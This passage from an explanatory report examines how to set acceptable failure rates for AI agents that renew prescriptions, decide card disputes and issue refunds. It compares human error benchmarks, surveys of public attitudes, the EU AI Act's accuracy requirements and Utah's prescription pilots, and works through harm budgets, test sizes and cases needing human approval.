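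| No single rate, with controls set by consequence | Perhaps for a skin cream, probably not for a blood thinner |

### The case for each standard

The CMA takes the first position when it makes businesses as responsible for an agent as for an employee. The best argument for it is that customers shouldn't lose rights because a shop has replaced a clerk with software. But this standard mostly settles who is responsible. An employer decides for itself how many mistakes a clerk can make before retraining or dismissal, and would have to do the same for an agent.

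The FDA is considering a "median clinician" as one possible comparator for generative AI devices. This standard is appealing because patients already rely on doctors of ordinary ability, so replacing them with an agent that does at least as well shouldn't increase the number of mistakes. Digital Health Insights points out that it is unclear how this comparison would fit with legal liability, or whether it would satisfy patients.

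The median doctor's performance is already a stricter standard than doctors face, since about half of them fall below it and still practise. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a survey of Australian dermatologists, 30.3% went further and said an AI system's error rate must match that of the best-performing dermatologist. Under that rule, a clinic would have to reject a system that made fewer errors than 90% of dermatologists, even if most of its patients would then see a dermatologist who made more errors than the system.

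Comparing an agent with the best available alternative avoids this problem because the standard is the care the patient would otherwise get. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) defend a version of this standard in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* They work in Danish radiology, where they expect a shortage of radiologists, and conclude that AI doesn't necessarily need a lower error rate than people if it keeps to reasonable standards and helps understaffed departments. Utah's AI office made a similar argument when it refused to require full medical records for AI prescription renewals, since pharmacists and telehealth doctors often renew prescriptions without them.

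Many people would hold AI to a stricter standard than humans because one fault can affect every customer at once. Two of the Swedish women interviewed in *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* gave this reason. They thought a radiologist who missed a few cancers in a day would do limited damage, while a systematic AI error could be catastrophic. Another argument is that a negligent doctor can lose their licence, but nobody can punish an agent.

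These are good reasons for extra controls, but it is less clear that they justify requiring a lower average error rate. A company can limit shared faults by trying each update on a few customers first, and it can make a named manager answerable for the agent, but a lower error limit does neither of these things. Demanding fewer errors can also leave people with a worse service. If a clinic rejected AI with an 8% error rate and kept human readers who made mistakes on 12% of X-rays, it would misread 40 more X-rays per 1,000.

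The remaining view is that no single failure rate makes sense, and that controls should depend on the consequences of a mistake. The OCC's framework for bank examiners is close to this view. Basing controls on consequences accounts for the difference between a late refund and a fatal prescription better than any average failure rate can. However, a company that sets controls without a target rate cannot tell whether they are good enough.

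### How often people make mistakes

A human benchmark requires someone to measure human error, and the result depends heavily on what they count.

Avery and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating the prevalence and causes of prescribing errors in general practice*, checked 6,048 prescription items from English family doctors. About one in 20 had an error in the prescription or in the monitoring the drug required, and about one in 550 had a severe error.

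Rates of diagnostic error vary with the task and the unit. Lenskjold and colleagues cite human error rates of 3% to 6% for general X-rays and 10% to 14% for deciding whether a knee X-ray shows osteoarthritis. The knee figure measures disagreement with experts, who can disagree with each other, so some of the "errors" may be matters of opinion. In *The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care* (2014), Singh, Meyer and Thomas estimated that about 5% of US adults experience a diagnostic error in outpatient care each year, counting missed opportunities to make a correct or timely diagnosis. Their figure is a share of people per year, so it can't be compared directly with a rate per X-ray.

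In a study published in 2012, the FTC asked 1,001 consumers to check their credit reports from the three main US bureaus. About 26% found at least one error that might matter to a lender, and 21% got a report changed after disputing it. The corrections moved about 5% of consumers into a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper loan. Many of the errors came from automated matching or from lenders' data, so the study measures the existing system more than human clerks.

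The same is true of payments. The average rate of unauthorised returns on the ACH network was 0.03% in 2012. That figure covers a largely automated system and leaves out mistakes that no customer reported.

Human customer service can be poor. The US Government Accountability Office made 420 test calls to the government's health insurance helpline for *Accuracy of Responses from the 1-800-MEDICARE Help Line Should Be Improved* (2004). Staff answered 61% of the calls accurately and 29% inaccurately, and the other 10% got no answer to the question. The study is old and covers only six questions about complicated rules, so a shop's staff may do much better on refunds. But the testers knew the right answers, so they could count mistakes that a caller would have believed.

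| Work | Broad count | Narrow count |
|---|---|---|
| English family doctors' prescriptions | Any error: 1 in 20 items | Severe error: 1 in 550 items |
| US credit reports | Possible error that might matter: 26% of people | Error that affected the risk category: 5% of people |
| Medicare helpline | No accurate answer: 39% of calls | Inaccurate answer: 29% of calls |

A company could make almost any prescription agent look good or bad by choosing whether to compare it with the doctors' rate for all errors or only for severe ones. An agent with errors in 1% of renewals would look five times as good as the doctors in the first comparison and more than five times as bad in the second. A fair comparison needs the same cases, the same definition of an error and reviewers who don't know whether a person or the agent did the work.

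### Where the human benchmark misleads

Even a carefully measured human error rate doesn't count people who are never served. Suppose 1,000 patients need a prescription renewal, but a clinic's doctors have time for only 800. The doctors get 2% of renewals wrong, and the agent gets 3% wrong.

| Who handles the renewals | Wrong renewals | Patients who get none |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors only | 16 | 200 |
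| Agent only | 30 | 0 |
| Doctors for 800, agent for 200 | 22 | 0 |

The agent does worse than the doctors, but using it for the 200 unserved patients is clearly better than leaving them without medicine, unless a wrong renewal does far more harm than a missed one. The table also shows that, although the agent can serve everyone, it is best to keep the doctors for the patients they can serve and use the agent for the rest.

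One objection is that "better than nothing" can justify permanently worse care for people who have few options. A clinic that gets used to a cheap agent may never hire the doctors it lacks. It would be reasonable to compare the agent with the best service the clinic could afford, not only with the service it provides now, and to repeat the comparison every year or so.

An agent may make mistakes as often as humans but not the same ones. Lenskjold and colleagues ask whether people would tolerate such an AI. The difference matters because existing checks are designed around human mistakes. If doctors get 2% of prescriptions wrong and pharmacists catch 70% of those errors, 0.6% of all prescriptions reach patients with an error. An agent with the same 2% rate might make less familiar mistakes, such as a sensible-looking prescription based on another patient's history. If pharmacists caught only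 20% of those, 1.6% of all prescriptions would reach patients with an error.

If a clinic uses both a doctor and an agent, and they fail on different cases, they can check each other. If the agent replaces the doctor, the clinic should compare their error rates after the pharmacist's check, and look separately at any type of mistake that doctors almost never make.

An equal average can also make things worse for one group. In this illustrative example, a shop's staff and its agent both get 50 of 1,000 refund requests wrong:

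| | Fluent English speakers (900) | Other customers (100) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 45 (5%) | 5 (5%) | 50 |
| Agent | 27 (3%) | 23 (23%) | 50 |

The agent meets the human benchmark, but customers who aren't fluent in English are more than four times as likely to get a wrong answer as before. The shop could require the agent to match its staff for each group as well as overall. This takes more testing, since a group that makes up a tenth of customers will supply only about a tenth of a random sample. Staff may also treat groups unequally, and matching them would then preserve the unfairness.

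Checking for this kind of harm can require sensitive data, such as customers' ethnicity. The European Union's AI Act originally let companies that supply high-risk AI systems process such data to find and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, extends this permission to companies that use those systems, and to suppliers and users of other AI, but only where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

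### Whether the public demands fewer errors from machines

The evidence is mixed, and the answer seems to depend partly on how researchers ask the question.

Staff in the Copenhagen radiology department where Lenskjold and colleagues work held AI to a stricter standard than people. When an AI system for diagnosing knee osteoarthritis misclassified its first patient, the team was surprised by its own scepticism. At a meeting, the team asked staff what error rate they would accept on this task, and the average answers were 11.3% for people and 6.8% for AI. The system had a 13% error rate in an earlier test, about the same as human readers. That was roughly what staff would accept from people, but almost twice what they would accept from AI.

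This informal poll covered 44 people who already used AI at work, after the researchers excluded one who would have accepted an 80% error rate from AI. The women in the Swedish interviews were also much more forgiving of a radiologist who missed a cancer, because they felt that "to err is human", and most expected healthcare technology not to make mistakes at all.

A far larger survey found that people didn't consistently demand more of algorithms than of human experts. Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021), in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms*, questioned a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany. Participants judged either algorithms or experts on three tasks: choosing job applicants, predicting whether offenders would commit another crime, and assessing how healthily people live. They expected about a quarter of the algorithms' decisions to be wrong but would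 accept far fewer errors.

The difference may come from the studies' designs. The Danish staff answered both questions in a row, which encourages comparison, while each German participant judged only one kind of decision-maker. The tasks and participants also differed, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

Patients may care less about who makes a decision when they have to weigh it against other features of a service. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease*, patients ranked different ways of deciding whether they needed more treatment. They cared most about the error rate and whether the result was checked. They cared little whether a person or AI made the decision, and had almost no preference between a human checker and an AI one. Some still wrote that AI shouldn't be used at all.

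Surveys like these can help a company anticipate that customers will react badly to a mistake, but they are a poor way to set a limit on errors. In the German survey, people on the lowest incomes would accept the most errors in credit scoring and people on the highest incomes the fewest. A lender that followed their answers could give poorer applicants a less accurate service because they were willing to accept more errors.

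People may also not realise what their answers imply. Rebitschek and colleagues applied the average answers to 1,000 borrowers, of whom 21 would default. Participants wanted the algorithm to catch 20 of the 21 and would let it wrongly flag 58 of the 979 who would repay. An algorithm with those results would flag 78 people, about three-quarters of whom would have repaid. Many participants might have objected to the result if they had seen it this way.

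### The EU AI Act's "appropriate" level of accuracy

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, but it sets no minimum score and no human benchmark. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use.

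High-risk uses include credit scoring and many medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. The insulin-dosing app from earlier would probably qualify. An ordinary refund agent or one that pays a company's suppliers probably wouldn't, so this rule covers only some of the agents that can do serious harm.

According to Recital 74, in the EU AI Act's explanatory introduction, the appropriate level of accuracy depends on the system's purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The required accuracy should therefore rise as technology improves. But this standard compares a system mainly with other technology, so an agent could match the best available systems and still make more mistakes than people do.

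A supplier's declared accuracy is useful because a bank can check it against its own results, but the choice of measure matters as much as the figure. If 2.1% of borrowers default, as in the German example, a program that approves everyone is 97.9% accurate but identifies none of the defaulters. A lender would learn much more from separate error rates for people who default and people who repay.

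These requirements don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them that July because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates depend on the type of system, as the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains:

| Type of high-risk system | Example | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems listed in Annex III | Credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
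| Systems in products covered by Annex I | Medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A type of system already on the market before the new requirements apply to it can stay there without meeting them until its design changes significantly. Agents may lose this exemption sooner than most software because their suppliers often replace the underlying model, although not every new model will necessarily count as a significant change. The Commission can also limit some of the Act's requirements where existing product law gives equal protection, which might eventually affect medical devices.

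Technical standards are supposed to explain how to comply with the EU's AI Act. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one the Commission has requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal, is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. By October 2026, they had completed only one harmonised standard for the Act. It covers providers' quality management and took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

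The accuracy standard, prEN 18229-4, is still a draft. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as terms, requirements and guidance for AI systems in any sector, so it is unlikely to contain a maximum error rate for prescriptions or loans. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) had already warned that standards might be unable to set accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system. The JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* recommends that standards instead require providers to show that their chosen measures and thresholds are appropriate.

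The provider will therefore still choose the number, much as a device manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk under ISO 14971. How strict the Act is in practice will depend largely on what the standards bodies accept as justification. Their work is hard for outsiders to follow, and on 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make it more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

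## Worked limits for three agents

An organisation can set a failure limit by deciding how many failures it will accept in a year and dividing by the number of tasks. The examples here are an agent that renews prescriptions at a clinic, one that decides card-payment disputes at a US bank, and one that answers questions and issues refunds for a British retailer. All the inputs are illustrative, apart from figures that come from a named source. Each example uses the same eight steps:

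1. List the ways the agent can fail, including refusing something it should approve.
2. Grade each failure as minor, serious or severe.
3. Find the legal minimum, meaning what the law requires whatever the failure rate.
4. Choose a comparator and find out how often it fails.
5. Set a harm budget for each grade, meaning how many failures a year may reach people and stay uncorrected.
6. Divide each budget by the number of tasks a year to get a limit on the residual failure rate.
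7. Divide that limit by the share of failures that review and reversal will miss, which gives the agent's own limit.
8. Work out how reliable each step must be, how much testing would show that the agent meets the limit, and which results should trigger a response.

Transport engineers already use separate limits for each grade of severity. In civil aviation, a failure that causes passengers some discomfort or slightly increases the crew's work may happen up to once in 1,000 flight hours, according to *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025). *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) sets a minimum average time between accidents for each severity of injury, then works out an automated car's allowed failure rate from how often it meets pedestrians.

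One task can contain several failures. Rabanser and colleagues score each task by its worst violation, so that many small errors can't outweigh one disaster. The examples use the same method.

### Renewing prescriptions

The clinic's agent handles 20,000 renewals a year for 5,000 patients. A minor failure delays a renewal by a day or two. A serious failure, such as renewing a drug despite a new side effect, could make someone ill enough to need treatment. A severe one, such as renewing a blood thinner for a patient with signs of internal bleeding, could kill or permanently injure. Wrongly refusing a renewal is also a failure, because going without medicine is dangerous. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that links patients not taking their medicines to about 125,000 US deaths a year.

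State and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived its requirements for its pilot, and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene. The clinic would need a similar waiver, however low its agent's failure rate.

The clinic compares the agent with the English family doctors whose prescriptions researchers checked in 2012. At their rates, 20,000 items would contain about 1,000 errors, 36 of them severe. The clinic is much stricter with the agent, allowing it 200 minor failures and ten serious ones a year, and one severe failure every ten years. If one severe failure in ten is fatal, each patient's yearly risk of death from the agent is 1 in 500,000, which falls in HSE's tolerable region.

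Ten serious failures in 20,000 renewals is 1 in 2,000. Pharmacists catch half of the serious and severe errors before the patient takes the drug, so the agent may make at most one serious error per 1,000 renewals. A renewal takes ten steps, so each step may cause a serious failure no more than about once in 10,000. By the rule of three, the clinic needs 3,000 test renewals without a serious failure to show that the agent meets the 1-in-1,000 limit. The same test could include up to 20 minor failures and still show that the minor rate is below 1%.

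At its limit, the agent would make 20 serious errors a year and pharmacists would catch ten of them, an average of 2.5 a quarter. The clinic investigates if they catch four in one quarter. An agent at half its limit would trigger an investigation by chance about once every six or seven years. An agent at twice its limit would have roughly a three in four chance of triggering one each quarter. The clinic suspends the agent after a single severe failure.

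### Deciding card disputes

The bank's agent decides 100,000 debit card disputes a year. Rejecting a valid claim is a minor failure if the claim is below $50, a serious one from $50 to $5,000, and a severe one above $5,000, because losing that much could leave a customer unable to pay the rent. The agent can also pay false claims, but only the bank loses money on those, so it can set the limit for them by weighing the losses against staff costs.

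Regulation E requires the bank to investigate on time and correct every error it confirms. The harm budget therefore limits how many wrong rejections the bank may fail to discover, and doesn't allow it to keep money it knows it owes.

To estimate how often human staff make mistakes, experienced staff re-decide a sample of old disputes without seeing the original answers. They conclude that human staff got 1.5% wrong, or 1,500 a year at this volume. The bank allows 1,000 minor failures and 100 serious ones a year, and one severe failure every two years. Customers appeal against 60% of the serious and severe errors and get their money back, so the agent can make 250 serious errors a year, or 1 in 400 disputes, and leave only 100 uncorrected. A dispute takes 20 steps, so the limit is one serious failure in 8,000 steps.

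An agent at that limit would cause about 12 or 13 successful appeals over serious errors a month. The bank investigates when the monthly count reaches 13, which would happen by chance about once in seven years with an agent at half its limit. This trigger is slow because appeals take time, and the count would also fall if the bank made it harder to appeal.

### Answering questions and issuing refunds

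The retailer's agent handles 200,000 requests a year. Most of its failures are minor, such as giving a wrong answer about delivery or refusing a valid £20 refund. Refusing a valid refund of £50 or more is a serious failure, and telling a customer that a recalled heater is still safe to use is a severe one.

British customers keep their legal right to a remedy for faulty goods whatever the agent tells them. The retailer compares the agent with its staff, who get 1% of requests wrong, or 2,000 a year. From the agent, it accepts 1,000 minor failures and 40 uncorrected serious ones a year, and one severe failure every five years. One in five customers with a serious problem complains and gets the money back, so the agent can make 50 serious errors a year, or 1 in 4,000 requests. The severe limit isn't raised in this way because a complaint can't undo harm such as a fire.

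The retailer's limit for serious errors is a tenth of the bank's because only a tenth of its requests involve £50 or more. Among those requests, the limit is 1 in 400, the same as the bank's, so the retailer can test 1,200 of them instead of 12,000 requests of every kind. At the limit, it would receive ten successful complaints a year about serious errors, so it can use the clinic's trigger of four in a quarter.

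### The limits for each grade

| Agent and grade | Failures allowed after checks | Limit after checks | Share caught or reversed | Agent's own limit | Limit per step | Test cases with no such failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions, minor | 200 a year | 1 in 100 | None | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 300 |
| Prescriptions, serious | 10 a year | 1 in 2,000 | 50% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
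| Prescriptions, severe | 1 in 10 years | 1 in 200,000 | 50% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 300,000 |
| Disputes, minor | 1,000 a year | 1 in 100 | None | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 | 300 |
| Disputes, serious | 100 a year | 1 in 1,000 | 60% | 1 in 400 | 1 in 8,000 | 1,200 |
| Disputes, severe | 1 in 2 years | 1 in 200,000 | 60% | 1 in 80,000 | 1 in 1.6 million | 240,000 |
| Refunds, minor | 1,000 a year | 1 in 200 | None | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 600 |
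| Refunds, serious | 40 a year | 1 in 5,000 | 20% | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 12,000 |
| Refunds, severe | 1 in 5 years | 1 in 1 million | None | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 5 million | 3 million |

The per-step limits use the compounding formula, with five steps for a refund request, and assume that the agent never repairs a mistake.

Separate limits matter because a combined limit could hide the worst failures. The clinic's three limits add up to about 1.1%, or 220 errors a year. An agent could meet a single limit of 1.1% while making 200 severe errors.

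To check for minor failures, each organisation can grade a random monthly sample large enough that an agent failing right at its limit would average two failures. The sample would be 200 renewals, 200 disputes or 400 refund requests. Four failures in a month would trigger a review.

### Cases that need a person's approval

None of the three organisations could show by random testing that its agent meets the severe limit. The clinic would need 300,000 renewals, or 15 years of work, and its supplier would have replaced the model many times by then. Each organisation can do better by testing only the cases in which a severe failure is possible:

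| Cases where a severe failure is possible | Cases a year | Agent's limit in these cases | Test cases with no severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewals of blood thinners and other high-risk drugs | 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Disputes over more than $5,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 800 | 2,400 |
| Questions about recalled products | 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

This saves a lot of grading, but the clinic would still take 15 years to see 15,000 high-risk renewals. It would have to test the agent mostly on simulated patients, so a physician should approve each high-risk renewal instead. At two minutes each, approval takes 33 hours a year, whereas grading 15,000 test cases would take 500 hours for every new version of the agent.

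Approval also makes the agent's limit testable. If physicians catch 90% of severe errors and pharmacists catch half of the rest, the limit on high-risk renewals rises to 1 in 500, and testing it takes 1,500 cases. If pharmacists miss everything that physicians miss, the limit is 1 in 1,000, and testing it takes 3,000 cases.

The bank could probably find 2,400 large disputes in its archive, but grading them at ten minutes each would take 400 hours per version. Approving 1,000 large claims would take 167 hours a year, so approval takes less time than testing.

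For the retailer, a person should answer every question about a recalled product. If the agent decides which of these questions to hand over, it can miss no more than 1 in 1,000, the same rate the retailer couldn't easily demonstrate by testing. Ordinary software should therefore compare each customer's orders with the recall list and send any match to staff. This check would still miss anyone who bought the heater second-hand.

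The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also singles out cases by drug, though without calculating a rate. Besides its rules for blood thinners, it proposed that the AI never renew a short course of steroids by itself, and that patients on long-term prednisone see a physician at day 60 and every three months after that.

A law that Utah drafted in November would require a licensed provider to evaluate each AI output before it reaches the patient, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). Checking only a sample, checking afterwards or giving a clinician too little time to judge each case would not qualify as "meaningful review". A system that acts without such review could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state.

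### How far volume and the catch rate move the limits

The next table changes one input at a time and shows the agent's own limit on serious failures.

| Agent | Original limit | Ten times the volume | 20% caught | 90% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 200 |
| Disputes | 1 in 400 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 800 | 1 in 100 |
| Refunds | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 500 |

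Ten times the volume makes every limit ten times as strict only if the harm budget stays fixed. A fixed budget is hard to justify for ordinary errors. Ten clinics with 20,000 renewals each could all use the original agent, while one company with 200,000 renewals would need an agent that fails a tenth as often to serve the same patients. A patient's risk doesn't depend on how many people the agent serves, so it seems fairer to let the budget grow with volume. A fixed budget makes more sense for faults that affect everyone at once, since a larger company can do more damage in a day.

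Changes in the catch rate affect the agent's limit most when the rate is already high. Raising it from 20% to 25% increases the limit by only about 7%, but raising it from 90% to 95% doubles the limit. Measurement errors also matter more at high catch rates. If the clinic believed that pharmacists caught 90% of errors and they actually caught 80%, twice as many failures as it had allowed for could reach patients. An organisation that isn't sure of its catch rate should use the low end of the plausible range.

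### Which steps are value judgments

Dividing a budget by the number of tasks is arithmetic. The catch rate has to be measured, listing failures takes expertise, and a lawyer is needed to find the legal minimum. The severity grades, the comparator and above all the harm budget are value judgments. The clinic can't calculate whether to allow one severe failure every ten years or one every 50. Choosing the test size also involves a small judgment, because 95% confidence means accepting a one in 20 chance of passing an agent whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit.

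Researchers disagree about who should set acceptable failure rates. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want a public authority to set the acceptable failure probability and the conditions of use. Engineers would then test whether the system's true failure rate is below that limit. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, lets whoever is responsible for the work set the limits, provided they do so before seeing any test results. Lonkar's approach is suitable when the organisation itself bears the losses from errors, but an outside authority should set or at least approve the limit when customers or patients bear the harm.

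In practice, authority varies by sector:

- **Clinic:** Utah's AI office and its licensing division agree the terms of a pilot, and the legislature decides whether to change the law permanently. The state's medical board has only an advisory role, although it argued that it was best placed to judge the pilot, as Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* describes.
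- **Bank:** The board sets the budget. Examiners can question it but can't impose a number through guidance.
- **Retailer:** Managers set the budget, and regulators and courts enforce customers' rights whatever it is.

Physicians are the right people to judge how dangerous a drug interaction is, but they have no special expertise in how many injuries are worth accepting so that more people can get their medicine. Patients have as much right to weigh in on that, and the clinic could ask a panel of them to review its grades and budgets before launch.

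### Published limits and methods

Utah has published numerical pass marks for a prescription agent. Its agreement with Legion Health, a virtual psychiatric clinic, covers renewals of drugs such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a physician must review each of the first 250 requests before it goes to the pharmacy, and the physician and the AI must agree on more than 98% of them. Physicians review the next 1,000 after they go to the pharmacy, and agreement must exceed 99%. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* confirms that Legion must pass each mark before moving on. Constantin (2026) reports in *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* that on 2 December 2026 Legion was still planning to start the pilot that year.

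Legion could pass with up to four disagreements in the first 250 cases and nine in the next 1,000. Nine in 1,000 would show only that the true disagreement rate is below about 1.6%, which is looser than the clinic's 1% limit on minor failures alone. The pass marks also don't separate disagreements by severity, so a dangerous renewal would count the same as a trivial one. Legion's agreement handles severe failures through fixed rules. The AI may not renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, and it must hand over any patient who shows signs of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. The worked method is similar, relying on people and fixed rules where testing can't show a low enough rate.

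Utah's earlier agreement with Doctronic sets no such pass mark. In its final phase, physicians would review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement, which would fall short of Legion's first pass mark. From January to September 2026, its AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Even if none of those had failed severely, 600 cases would show only that the severe failure rate is below 0.5%, which is 500 times the clinic's limit.

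Lonkar's method for finance is very similar to the one in the worked example. It sets a separate limit for each critical error in a document, such as a wrong amount or a missing minus sign, so a good overall score can't make up for failing one of them. Lonkar calculates that showing an error rate below 0.1% takes about 2,995 cases without an error, close to the 3,000 in the prescription example. The paper is theoretical and reports no results from a real system.

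*DelistBench* (2026) tested AI models on a related task, filling in a database of corporate events. The target was an error rate of no more than 5% among records accepted without human review. Gemini 3.6 Flash met it with 3.7%, but GPT-5.6 Luna reached 6.8%, even though its settings had been tuned to the target on other data. The models were good at recognising that no event had happened, but 44% to 71% of the accepted records that did contain an event were wrong, which a bank could not tell from the overall error rate.

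A strict limit can also block improvements. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) tested a gate that rejects changes to an AI credit system if they appear to make results worse by more than 0.5 percentage points. In one difficult test, the gate rejected a correct repair 24 times because of random variation, and the system recovered in only five of ten runs. With a tolerance of one percentage point, it recovered in all ten. Neither setting let a harmful change through, so the test doesn't show how much extra protection the stricter one gives.

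For support agents, *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) recommends writing the acceptance tests before building the system. Its example is an assistant that answers employees' questions about company policy and must not give wrong advice about eligibility or reveal personal data. Like the worked method, the paper treats rare safety failures separately from ordinary ones.
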